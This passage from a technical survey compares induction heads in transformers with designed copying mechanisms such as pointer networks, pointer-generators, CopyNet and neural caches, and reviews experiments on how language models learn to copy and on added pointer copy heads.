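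Shifting the keys keeps B and C as separate candidates, each of which fully matches the query. If the query is shifted instead, the model has to merge two locations into one vector before it searches. For example, suppose the position vectors are $p_j = (\cos 20^\circ j,\ \sin 20^\circ j)$ and the duplicate-token head divides its attention equally between the As at positions 1 and 3. After the one-step turn, the query is the average of $p_2$ and $p_4$. Its dot product with each of these is 0.88, but its dot product with $p_3$ is 0.94. The best match is therefore the A at position 3, rather than B or C.

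Real position vectors combine many angles, and some of these separate neighbouring positions better, but the two locations still have to share a query. CopyNet's selective read can blend locations in the same way, but it probably didn't do so often because its weights tended to concentrate on one position.

Matching several tokens helps an induction head to choose, unless the text repeats the longer run too.

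### Copying by content or by position

A model could avoid the problem of repeated text by tracking positions, as CopyNext does. Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024), in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, investigated which method transformers learn. They trained eight-layer transformers to imitate ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that answers by rearranging the user's words. Given "It seems like you hate me", ELIZA replies "What makes you think I hate you?", copying "hate" from the input. In the training data, random letters replaced most of the user's words, so the models could not rely on meaning.

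A model can copy the required letters by content, as an induction head does. It finds where the last few letters occurred before and copies the letter that followed them. It can also copy by position, using the number of tokens it has written and the lengths of the input's segments to work out where the next letter is. Copying by position works no matter how repetitive the input is, but it requires exact counting.

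Friedman and colleagues trained models on four datasets that differed in how often the same run of letters recurred within a sentence. The model trained on the least repetitive data did well on similar sentences and much worse on repetitive ones, as a content-based copier would. The model trained on the most repetitive data did poorly on less repetitive sentences. The model trained on a moderately repetitive dataset did best across the full range.

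The researchers then compared attention scores for two kinds of wrong candidate. One followed the same letters as the correct token but stood elsewhere, and the other stood in the correct position but followed different letters. The models trained on the less repetitive datasets scored the candidate with matching letters higher once at least three letters matched. Only the model trained on moderately repetitive data favoured the candidate in the correct position even for the longest matches tested.

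Training data therefore influenced the method, but no model used either method alone. In every model, scores rose as more letters matched. The comparison averaged over the heads in the final layer, so it doesn't show which heads produced the copies. Friedman and colleagues had removed the models' position encodings, which may have made counting harder and favoured copying by content, although the models can still infer position from the attention mask.

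### Words outside the vocabulary

All three designed copiers can output a word that is missing from their vocabulary if it appears in the text they copy from, whereas an induction head can only raise the logits of words already in the model's vocabulary.

Subword vocabularies made this difference less important, but copying a name may now take several steps. If a model copies each piece correctly with probability 0.95, it copies a whole four-piece name correctly with probability 0.81. In the ELIZA experiments, which also required copying token by token, accuracy fell considerably as the number of tokens to copy increased.

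Word pieces are also weaker evidence of a match than whole words, because many words share them. In an example from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy" when given only "N". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan". Both endings are already likely because they form common pairs with "N", and the earlier text makes one of them more likely. This is consistent with a mechanism that multiplies existing probabilities.

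### When there is nothing to copy

In the text A B C D, there is no earlier D. The pointer-generator can copy less by raising its gate, and CopyNet can do so by lowering its copy scores. The neural cache's gate is fixed, so with $\lambda = 0.3$ the cached words B, C and D still share 30% of the predicted probability.

Gu and colleagues considered a shared softmax more flexible than a gate. See and colleagues preferred a gate because it can raise or lower the probability of all copied words at once. Neither group compared the two methods directly. Grave and colleagues got slightly better results with a fixed gate than with a shared softmax, but they trained neither version of the cache, so their result is weak evidence of how a learned gate would compare.

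The sentinel of Merity and colleagues is the closest designed equivalent of the induction head's default position. However, the sentinel's weight also sets the vocabulary's share of the prediction, so more copying always reduces the vocabulary distribution's influence. When an induction head attends to its default position, it writes very little, and the other components still add the same amounts to the logits.

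In both designs, longer texts have more candidates. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a match scores 5, the start token 3 and every other token 0. With 500 other tokens, the match gets only 22% of the attention. If there is no match, the start token gets 4%. An induction head therefore needs much larger differences between scores to work in long texts. The model of Merity and colleagues limits the problem by searching only the last 100 words.

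### When the model should hold back a copy

A copier sometimes finds a good match that it should not use. The pointer-generator, for example, tended to repeat itself until See and colleagues added coverage. They also tried dividing each position's attention by the total it had already received, but this was too destructive and lowered performance. They suspected that giving the attention mechanism this total as an input, as coverage does, works better than overriding its output afterwards.

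*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small that does override other components. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". If these were the only two candidates and the logit of "love" were 1 higher, lowering it by 2 would reduce the probability of "love" from 73% to 27%.

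An induction head searches for the current token, here "and", while the copy-suppression head searches for the token that the model is about to predict. To test this, McDougall and colleagues used each token's output vector as a query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the token's own key scored highest. They also found that, in the head's OV circuit, attending to a token put it among the ten whose logits fell the most for 84.70% of tokens.

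The researchers then removed everything the head did except attend to strongly predicted tokens and lower their logits. The remaining behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. They do not know why training produces such heads, or exactly when and how strongly this one acts. They believe copy suppression also explains the heads that Olsson and colleagues found to match like induction heads but lower the attended token's logit. Their evidence comes mainly from one head in a small model.

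This correction works because logits can go down as well as up. In a pointer-generator, the vocabulary distribution can only add to a word's probability. If copying contributes 0.7 to the probability of "love", the total can't fall below 0.7. The model has to prevent the copy earlier, through its gate or through its attention, which is where coverage acts. Coverage only discourages reusing a source position, whereas copy suppression can lower the probability of a wrong copy the first time the model predicts it.

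Copy suppression can make a copying head seem less important than it is when researchers remove the head to measure its effect. McDougall and colleagues used sentences about John and Mary that end "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where three heads copy "John" to the output. When the researchers removed those three heads, later heads compensated for part of the loss. Two copy-suppression heads supplied 39% of this compensation. They suppressed "John" less because the model no longer predicted it confidently.

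### Copying by meaning

Induction heads and designed copiers can both match by meaning. The pointer sentinel model matched "mr." with "bruce", and the neural cache compares whole contexts. Olsson and colleagues found a more abstract case in their 13-billion-parameter model. They gave it lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. That head also met the definition of an induction head on repeated random tokens.

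A pointer can match by meaning, but it can output only the word it points to. An attention head writes a vector, so it can pass on some of a word's properties without repeating the word. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helped the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified heads that copy the meaning of a whole word, which they call concept induction heads. To find them, they used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained random tokens, then the word, then the same random tokens again, so the next token should be "w". At that point they inserted each head's output into another prompt, whose first half contained unrelated tokens. They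 then supplied "w" and measured whether the insertion had made "ax" more likely.

A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely, but not "ax". Some heads did make "ax" more likely, which suggests they carried information about the whole word. When the researchers used random tokens instead of real words, the largest effect was at most a third as big. The heads that carried whole words also tended to attend to a word's last token, such as "ane" in "windowpane", where models usually store the word's meaning. Ordinary induction heads attended to the first token, "window".

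Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each kind of head with their average values, which removes the information specific to a prompt. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept induction heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. After ordinary induction heads were removed, the model could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. It could copy lists of English words after either change, since it could use their tokens or their meanings. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing ordinary induction heads were less clear in a fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

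Without its 32 strongest ordinary induction heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it had copied exactly. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form. A pointer can't make this kind of error, because it copies each word exactly as it appears in the source.

The best evidence that these heads carry meaning comes from moving their outputs between languages. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of another group, the function vector heads, changed the output language but kept the meaning of the word being translated.

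The division between concept and ordinary induction heads is not sharp. Some heads attended to both the next token and the end of the next word. For single-token words, the two kinds also differed less in which tasks they affected. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept induction heads had copied individual tokens earlier in training, but this pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

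## What is built in and what is learned in each kind of model

Every model discussed here has both a design and trained weights, so this section compares how much of the copying comes from each, rather than treat copying as simply designed or learned. Researchers designed the copying components of 2015 to 2017, while transformers learn induction heads in training.

An architecture allows many settings of the weights, and each setting $\theta$ gives a different model, $f_\theta$. For any behaviour, such as following the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]:

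- The architecture permits the behaviour if at least one $f_\theta$ shows it.
- The architecture forces the behaviour if every $f_\theta$ shows it.
- Training selects the behaviour if the architecture permits it without forcing it, and training ends at a $\theta$ that shows it.

A pointer network always copies, because its output is an input position whatever its weights are. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't implement the induction rule, while a two-layer transformer can, but only with suitable weights.

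| Model | What the architecture fixes | What training determines |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer network | Every output is an input item | Which item |
| Pointer-generator | Attention weights count as word probabilities, scaled by a gate | Where attention falls and when the gate favours copying |
| CopyNet | Copy scores share a softmax with the vocabulary, and the decoder receives the states of matching words | The scores and the step to the next word |
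| Neural cache | The comparison, the shift and a constant gate | The hidden states, which the network learns for ordinary prediction |
| Two-layer transformer | Heads move vectors between positions, and later heads can read what earlier ones wrote | Whether any head copies, what it matches and how it makes the shift |

What a model learns also depends on its training data, so researchers can build copying into the data without changing the architecture. In one version of a 2014 method, Luong and colleagues numbered the unknown words in each source sentence and gave the matching words in the translation the same numbers.

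The claim that induction heads were new because transformers learned them rests on three premises:

- Researchers built copying into the earlier models.
- Nothing in a transformer is built for copying.
- Nobody had previously seen a model copy without a copy module.

### How much copying the pointer models had built in

A pointer-generator forces very little copying. Its gate never reaches exactly 0 or 1, and a softmax never gives exactly zero, so every word of the article always has some probability, though it can be tiny. With the gate at 0.999, copying would supply a thousandth of each prediction, and the model would behave as if it had no pointer. This is why the same architecture could copy heavily on CNN/Daily Mail and far less on XSum in the experiments of Wilber and colleagues.

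Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, treat the choice between copying and generating as a hidden variable, which training never labels. Suppose a pointer-generator gives copying a probability of 0.5, and the correct word has a probability of 0.6 if the model copies and 0.1 if it generates. The total is $0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35$, of which copying supplies 0.3, or 86%. Training raises the total, and the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the gate's input, before the sigmoid, is the difference between copying's share and the current probability of copying:

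$$\frac{0.3}{0.35} - 0.5 \approx 0.36$$

The gradient is positive, so training makes copying more likely in similar situations. It would have been negative if generating had been the better route. The gate therefore learns to copy when copying works better than generating.

Gehrmann and colleagues also tested training with labels, matching each summary to its article and fixing the copy attention on the matching source word. This model's ROUGE-1 score was 37.70, compared with 39.12 for an unlabelled pointer-generator with a penalty for repetition. Adding a separate network to choose which source words the finished model could copy raised ROUGE-1 to 41.22, partly by breaking up long copies. The model had learned to copy more text verbatim than the researchers wanted. Without the separate network, more than half of the copied words were in runs of over ten words, compared with 10% in the human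 summaries.

The first premise is only partly true, because researchers built in a route from the source to the output but the models learned where and when to use it.

### How much of a copier attention already supplies

A transformer has no component whose only function is to copy, but attention already does much of what copying requires. It scores positions, gives some of them more weight and moves information from them. To make a pointer network, Vinyals and colleagues only had to leave out the last step and use the weights over positions as the output.

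Gehrmann and colleagues made a similar change to a transformer, using the weights of one randomly chosen attention head as the copy distribution. With the repetition penalty, this model scored 39.25 on ROUGE-1, close to the 39.12 of their recurrent pointer-generator. An ordinary attention head can therefore learn to serve as a pointer. The result doesn't show that heads do this by default, because this head's weights fed directly into the output during training.

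Comparisons with other architectures also suggest that attention makes copying easier to learn. Gonon and colleagues gave transformers and several models without attention similar amounts of computation on their match-and-copy task. The transformers solved it reliably, while the others did substantially worse. The models without attention included state-space models, which, like recurrent networks, carry information forward in a fixed-size state. However, Gonon and colleagues note that other researchers have designed models without attention that reliably solve some tests of associative recall.

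A transformer still has to learn much that is built into the designed copiers. It has to learn an OV circuit that copies and the one-step shift that the neural cache has from the start. The second premise is true if it means that transformers have no copy module, but their design clearly favors copying.

### Copying without a copy module before 2021

Some of the papers that introduced copy modules contained evidence against the third premise. For example, Gu and colleagues' attention-only baseline could copy many new random strings. In Gehrmann and colleagues' experiments, only 6.6% of the words in summaries written by a model without a pointer were absent from the article, compared with 14.8% in human summaries. This is weak evidence of copying, because many of the shared words were probably common ones such as "the".

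In *Context and Copying in Neural Machine Translation*, Knowles and Koehn (2018) trained models to translate between English and German, using attention and subword vocabularies but no copy module. Between 1.8% and 9.2% of the words in their training collections stayed the same in translation, mostly names and numbers.

To separate the influence of a word from that of its context, they replaced the name in sentences such as "Therefore, Mrs Ashton, your role in this is invaluable" with other words. "June" had stayed unchanged in only 0.8% of its training examples, but after "Mrs" the model copied it and wrote "Frau June". It also copied "Lutreo", which it had never seen. In most contexts, the model copied more than 80% of the names that usually stay the same in translation, including names absent from the training data. It seldom copied words that it had learned to translate, except in contexts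 where copying was common in the training data.

The form of a word also affected whether it was copied. When Knowles and Koehn changed the capitalization of unfamiliar names, the English-to-German model copied 40.2% of them in lower case, 81.7% with their normal capitals and 94.4% in all capitals. The model had no direct access to individual letters, so it must have learned which subword units tend to occur in copied words.

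The model made two kinds of mistakes that a pointer can't make, which suggests that it was reconstructing words rather than copying them intact. It changed "Bishnu" to "Bischnu", which looks more German, and sometimes replaced an uncommon place name such as "Halle" with a more common one, such as "Dublin".

These experiments show that a model can learn both how and when to copy without a copy module, but not that it followed the induction rule. A translation model can find the word to copy by matching its place in the source sentence, without searching for an earlier occurrence of the last word it wrote.

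#### Language models without attention

An LSTM language model has no pointer or attention, so it can copy only what its hidden state has retained. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) tested such a model by changing the text it had read and measuring how much worse its predictions became. The table gives the increase in perplexity on the Penn Treebank, with up to 300 words of context.

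| Where the next word had appeared before | After removing that word from the context | After removing everything more than 50 words back |
|---|---|---|
| Within the last 50 words | almost 9% | about 3.5% |
| Only more than 50 words back | 2% | 12% |

For words that had appeared recently, the earlier occurrence mattered more than the distant text, which suggests that the LSTM was copying them. Removing a word that had appeared only further back did little harm, and the model seemed to predict such words from the general subject of the text.

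The neural cache helped most with distant words. Without it, their perplexity was 28% higher on the Penn Treebank and 53% higher on WikiText-2, compared with 22% and 32% for nearby words. The cache thus added something that the LSTM had learned to do only at short range. It made predictions worse for many words that had not appeared before, as one would expect from its fixed gate.

Removing a word can't show which rule the LSTM used to copy it. A model that favours recent words, whatever came before them, would also do worse after losing the earlier occurrence. Changing the word order is more informative, because the induction rule depends on which word followed which. Khandelwal and colleagues found that shuffling all the words more than 50 places back had almost no effect, whereas replacing them with unrelated text made predictions worse. This suggests the LSTM made little or no use of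 the induction rule at that distance. The experiment doesn't show whether it used the rule at shorter distances.

#### Summarizers that dropped the pointer

By 2019 some researchers were leaving the pointer out of summarizers. The transformer in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) has neither a copy mechanism nor coverage. Its designers wanted a simple model with few settings to tune. With a subword vocabulary, they rarely had problems with out-of-vocabulary words, and they reduced repetition by preventing the model from repeating any three-word sequence.

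In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) pretrained a nearly standard encoder-decoder transformer to restore damaged documents. They masked 30% of the tokens and shuffled the sentences, and the model had to write out the original. Most of the original words were still in the input, so the model could reduce its loss by copying them. Lewis and colleagues point out that summarization similarly requires copying information from the input while changing its form.

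Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, pretrained a standard transformer to write out a document's important sentences, most of which had been removed from the input. They left the other 20% in the input so that the model could copy them. The training examples thus encouraged copying without the pointer that See and colleagues had added to the architecture.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores. The scores for the New York Times articles use a different version of the measure, so they can be compared only with one another.

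| Model | Pointer | Pretraining | CNN/Daily Mail | New York Times | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator with coverage | Yes | No | 39.53 | 43.71 | 28.10 |
| Transformer | No | No | 40.21 | 35.75 | 29.41 |
| Transformer with pretrained encoder | No | Yes | 41.72 | 48.92 | 38.76 |
| BART | No | Yes | 44.16 | – | 45.14 |
| PEGASUS | No | Yes | 44.17 | – | 47.21 |

The most informative results are on the New York Times dataset, where the transformer scored eight ROUGE points below the pointer-generator without pretraining and five points above it with a pretrained encoder, still without a pointer. Pretraining more than made up for the missing pointer, although some of the gain probably came from better use of language rather than better copying. ROUGE measures only the finished summary, so it can't show what replaced the pointer.

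Some models kept the pointer after others had dropped it. *Pretraining-Based Natural Language Generation for Text Summarization* (2019) added a copy gate to a transformer because some summary words were outside its vocabulary. *Repurposing Decoder-Transformer Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reported competitive results from a decoder-only transformer without the usual summarization components.

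The third premise is therefore false as stated. Several groups had observed models copying without a copy module before 2021, but they examined the models' outputs and did not trace the copying to particular weights.

### The sudden formation of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training to see when induction heads formed. They again measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. This difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms) early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed nearly constant. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct 500th token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, on a geometric average.

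Induction heads formed in the same period, which Olsson and colleagues call the phase change. In their large models, this change came 1% to 2% of the way through training. It left a visible bump in the training loss, which otherwise fell at a steadily slowing rate. One-layer models, which formed no induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning.

The predictions changed as the induction rule would suggest. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing repeated occurrences of "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The new behaviour lowered the average loss even though it caused mistakes where the text departed from its earlier pattern.

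No scheduled change in the training settings explains the timing, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. But the coincidence doesn't prove that induction heads caused all of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might first learn to combine layers at this point, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. For the large models, they had only 15 snapshots from all of training, too few to establish the timing precisely.

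The constant 0.4 nats can also be misleading, because the loss on the 50th token continues to fall and the loss on the 500th token must fall by the same amount to keep that advantage. Other mechanisms may produce this improvement later in training.

### Building in the one-step shift

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each head mix the preceding position's key into the current one, which removes the need for an extra layer:

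$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\, k^h_{j-1}$$

A head with smeared keys mixes the ordinary key at each position with the key at the position before it. Head $h$ learns a single number, $\alpha^h$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a share between 0 and 1. This share is the weight on $k^h_j$, the head's ordinary key at position $j$. When the share is 1, the head has ordinary keys, and when it is 0, each position has the key of the position before it.

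In the sequence A B C A, with one-hot vectors and a score of 5 for a full match, a share of 0.2 gives position 2 a key that is 80% A and 20% B. For the query A, the four positions score 1, 4, 0 and 1, so B gets 89% of the attention. If the share is 0.5, the scores are 2.5, 2.5, 0 and 2.5, and B gets only 32%. With ordinary keys, the head would attend mostly to the two As. The architecture now allows a one-layer model to follow the induction rule, but the model still has to learn a suitable share and how to match and copy.

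One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models had hardly done. Models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training than they did without smeared keys. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers made the architectural change that should matter if the theory is right. The result suggests that learning the shift is part of what delays induction heads in an ordinary transformer. Olsson and colleagues warn that large models may still use additional mechanisms.

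The experiment also shows that copying can be partly designed and partly learned. As in the neural cache, the designers supply a way to make the shift, but here the model learns whether to use it.

### What the training data contributes

A transformer capable of induction may not learn it, since it can also rely on word pairs stored in its weights. If the same pairs recur throughout the training data, storing them may be enough.

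*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that transformers learned to learn from context when items came in bursts instead of being spread evenly, and when the data contained many rare classes of item. The effect was stronger when an item's meaning changed from one context to another. Bursts make it likely that something useful appeared recently. A model has few chances to memorize each rare class, and changing meanings make a memorized answer unreliable.

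Natural language has all these properties, and a few of its words are very common while most are rare. A single model trained on data with a similarly skewed distribution learned both to use context and to rely on stored associations. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not develop in-context learning, so neither the data nor the architecture was sufficient alone.

These results are about in-context learning in general, but they are relevant to induction heads. When a task consists of examples, each followed by its label, a model can solve it by finding the most similar example and copying its label.

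Gonon and colleagues review several artificial tasks in which a model can easily avoid learning a general copier. If the matching tokens always come from a small fixed set, a model can memorize the set and learn a circuit that works only for those tokens. If the matching token has a different average value from the others, a model can find it without comparing it with the query. They also cite evidence that induction-like circuits can form and later disappear.

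Training data also affects how much models without induction heads copy. *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that translation models may copy words they should translate if too many training pairs have identical source and target sentences.

### Two mathematical accounts of how the circuit emerges

To explain why training finds the circuit, researchers have studied cases simple enough to analyse exactly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a model with two layers of one head each. The input is a list of item and label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to output that item's label. If each item, label and position is a vector of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, which is 28,672 when $D$ is 32.

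The paper proves that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways. It assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Consider a block of weights that compares items with items, and let $G$ be its average gradient. Since rotating all the items makes no difference to the data,

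$$F G F^\top = G \quad \text{for every rotation or reflection } F$$

Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this condition, so $G = cI$ for some number $c$. The block starts at zero, and every step adds another multiple of the identity, so a single number describes the block throughout training. Similar reasoning for the other blocks gives 19 numbers in total.

In experiments, only three of these numbers were large by the end of training. One made each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does. Another made the final item attend to the label that had retrieved the same item. The third passed that label to the output. Together they form an induction head. The head formed slightly faster when only these three were allowed to change, so it did not need the other 16.

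The paper also proves that the three numbers always grow in the same order, and that the time until the head forms increases with the square of the context length. However, a fixed matrix relates each label's position vector to that of its item, which makes the pairing easier to learn, and the data has none of the irregularities of ordinary text.

Gonon and colleagues ask why training settles on sharp copying when other solutions might also fit the data. In a simplified attention model, they found that the weights kept growing while their direction approached the one with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest gap between the correct position's score and that of any other position.

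Attention becomes sharper as the weights grow. If the correct position scores 1 and three others score 0, the correct position gets 48% of the attention. Multiplying all the weights in the score by 5 widens the gap from 1 to 5 and raises that share to 98%. Gonon and colleagues proved that training approaches this solution if the loss falls to zero and several technical conditions hold. They did not prove that training always does so.

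Their full transformers made little progress for a long period, then their loss dropped sharply. The scores for previous-token heads and induction heads rose at the same time. The researchers then froze the trained attention layers, replaced only the input and output layers, and trained these new layers on images of handwritten characters. The model adapted quickly, which suggests that it had learned a general way to match and copy, rather than one that worked only for the original random vectors.

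### The preference for the next token

If pretraining selects induction heads, it should strengthen them more than similar circuits that are less useful for predicting text. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested this by comparing two kinds of retrieval. In the sequence A B C B, an induction head retrieves C, the token after the earlier B, while what the paper calls an anti-induction circuit would retrieve A, the token before that B.

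Induction and anti-induction circuits can start with the same previous-token head, which writes A at position 2. An anti-induction head matches that position's own token, B, and copies the stored A, while an induction head does the reverse.

To find out whether the architecture favours either direction, Veitsman and colleagues used C-RASP[pos], a simple programming language for describing what transformers can compute. If a program in this language solves a task, an existing theorem guarantees that a transformer trained under idealized conditions can solve longer examples than it saw in training. For every task they studied, such a program existed either for both directions or for neither.

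Pretrained models were nevertheless better at retrieving the token after a match than the one before it. This was true of all four models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The strings contained 10 to 50 letters and digits, and the difference appeared at every length tested and with every prompt. It remained when the prompts contained only examples, so words such as "left" and "right" can't have caused it.

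Further training on the tasks removed the difference wherever the theory guaranteed success on longer strings. The models also had stronger induction circuits than anti-induction circuits. The likely reason is that pretraining rewards next-token prediction, and what followed a word earlier often helps predict what will follow it again. This is good evidence that training selected for induction, because according to the theory the architecture favors neither direction.

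Pretraining did not remove all the limits of the architecture. The theory does not guarantee accurate copying of long strings with repeated tokens, because a token that has had several successors doesn't determine what comes next. The pretrained models copied such strings almost perfectly up to 50 tokens, but they made mistakes when Veitsman and colleagues gave them meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Most of these mistakes began after a token that had more than one successor in the paragraph.

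## Adding a designed copy head to present-day transformers

In an October 2026 study, Godey and Artzi trained transformers with a pointer from the start, and these models predicted text better than ordinary transformers at every size tested. This suggests that attention heads don't already do everything a pointer can do, because if they did, adding a pointer should change little. A neural cache did nothing for a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer in the same study, but it was attached to a finished model.

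### How the copy head works

The copy head sits beside the ordinary output layer and reads the same final hidden states. Let $h_t$ be the final state at position $t$, and $D$ its length. With learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the head scores every position $\tau$ up to and including $t$:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_\tau = W_K h_\tau, \qquad \alpha_t(\tau) = \underset{\tau \le t}{\operatorname{softmax}}\left(\frac{k_\tau^\top q_t}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad p_{\text{copy}}(w) = \sum_{\tau:\, x_\tau = w} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

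This is a pointer distribution over the text so far. Two numbers decide how much it counts. Godey and Artzi add an entry called "copy" to the vocabulary, which is never a correct answer, and the probability $c_t$ that the output layer gives to this entry serves as a gate. They also add a learned key, the sink, which competes with the positions for the pointer's attention and receives a share $s_t$. The final prediction is

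$$p(w) = (1 - \lambda_t)\, p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{copy}}(w), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t (1 - s_t)$$

In the text A B C A, suppose the gate is 0.8, the sink gets 0.1 of the attention, and the pointer gives B 0.9 of the rest. Then $\lambda_t$ is 0.72. If the vocabulary distribution gives B 0.1, its final probability is $0.28 \times 0.1 + 0.72 \times 0.9 \approx 0.68$. In A B C D, the gate might still be 0.8 by mistake, but if the sink gets 0.95, $\lambda_t$ is 0.04. The sink works like the pointer sentinel, but the gate gives the model a second way to avoid copying.

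Training uses only the usual next-token loss, without labels for when or where to copy. The head adds about 0.5% to the largest model's parameters and about 3% to its computation.

### Training speed, perplexity and long texts

Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion. They compared three attention designs. In full-attention models, every layer can read all the earlier text. In their sliding-window models, each layer reads only the most recent 256 tokens. Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer.

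At 1.7 billion parameters, the models with a copy head reached the final loss of their ordinary counterparts 1.25 times faster with full or hybrid attention, and twice as fast with a sliding window. The table gives perplexities on web text. The two model sizes were tested on different documents, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Parameters | Attention | Ordinary | With copy head | Reduction |
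|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | Full | 16.33 | 15.83 | 3.1% |
| 135 million | Hybrid | 16.37 | 15.84 | 3.2% |
| 135 million | Sliding window | 16.89 | 16.02 | 5.2% |
| 1.7 billion | Full | 9.17 | 9.06 | 1.2% |
| 1.7 billion | Hybrid | 9.20 | 9.06 | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | Sliding window | 9.65 | 9.24 | 4.2% |

The smaller models' figures are averages over three training runs, which differed by only a few hundredths of a point. The sliding-window models gained the most, as one would expect, because the copy head gives them access to text outside their attention window. But the full-attention models could already attend to all the text, so their gain must have another source.

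A weak baseline could make any addition look useful. The NanoGPT speedrun provides a strong one, because participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports a drop from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026. When Godey and Artzi entered, adding a copy head improved the existing record by 11.3%.

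On seven standard benchmarks, the copy head raised the average accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter models by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The largest gains, 2.5 to 4 points, were on LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage. After further training on instructions and answers, the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following rose from 24.2 to 26.4 with full attention and from 18.9 to 24.0 with sliding-window attention.

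To test retrieval from long texts, Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler text and asked for it at the end. The training texts were about 4,000 tokens long.

| Attention | Ordinary | With copy head |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Hybrid | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Sliding window | 14.3% | 99.4% |

Without the copy head, the sliding-window model found the number only when it was within the last 256 tokens. The full-attention model failed completely from 16,000 tokens on, with or without the copy head, so adding the head did not fix a network that could not handle that length. Finding a number is also the easiest kind of task for a pointer. On BABILong, where a model has to use facts scattered through a long text, the copy head raised the sliding-window model's score only from 13.8% to 16.1%.

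A further experiment tested whether the copy head could retrieve information without help from ordinary attention. The models answered questions from a set of documents, but the question and answer tokens could access the documents only through the copy head. With five irrelevant documents in the set, the models kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy they had when all their layers had access to the documents.

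### Pointers and other changes to the output layer

Three years earlier, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, had also found that pointers still helped transformers, but concluded that most of the benefit did not come from pointing. Their explanation starts from a limit on what an output layer can express. Suppose a text mentions a king and a woman, and either word could come next. Related words often have output vectors that form a parallelogram, so that

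$$w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$$

Multiplying both sides by the hidden state shows that the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". If "king" and "woman" both have a logit of 4, the other two logits add up to 8, so at least one of them is 4 or more. The model therefore can't make "king" and "woman" equally likely without making "queen" or "man" at least as likely, even though neither makes sense there.

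A pointer avoids this because it scores positions in the text. Chang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, the context partition, which computes two vectors from the hidden state, one to score words that have appeared in the text and one to score all other words. It doesn't compare the current state with any earlier one. They added each remedy to GPT-2 and continued its training. In the small version, perplexity on web text fell from 18.74 to 18.48 with the context partition and to 18.43 with a pointer-generator. In the medium version, each lowered it from 15.71 to 15.60.

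These results come from models that had already learned to copy without a pointer. Godey and Artzi also trained simplified versions of the same designs from scratch, along with the gates from See and colleagues and from Gu and colleagues. All the models had 135 million parameters, and all the true pointers used the same queries and keys.

| Output layer | Full attention | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
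| Ordinary | 16.34 | 16.88 |
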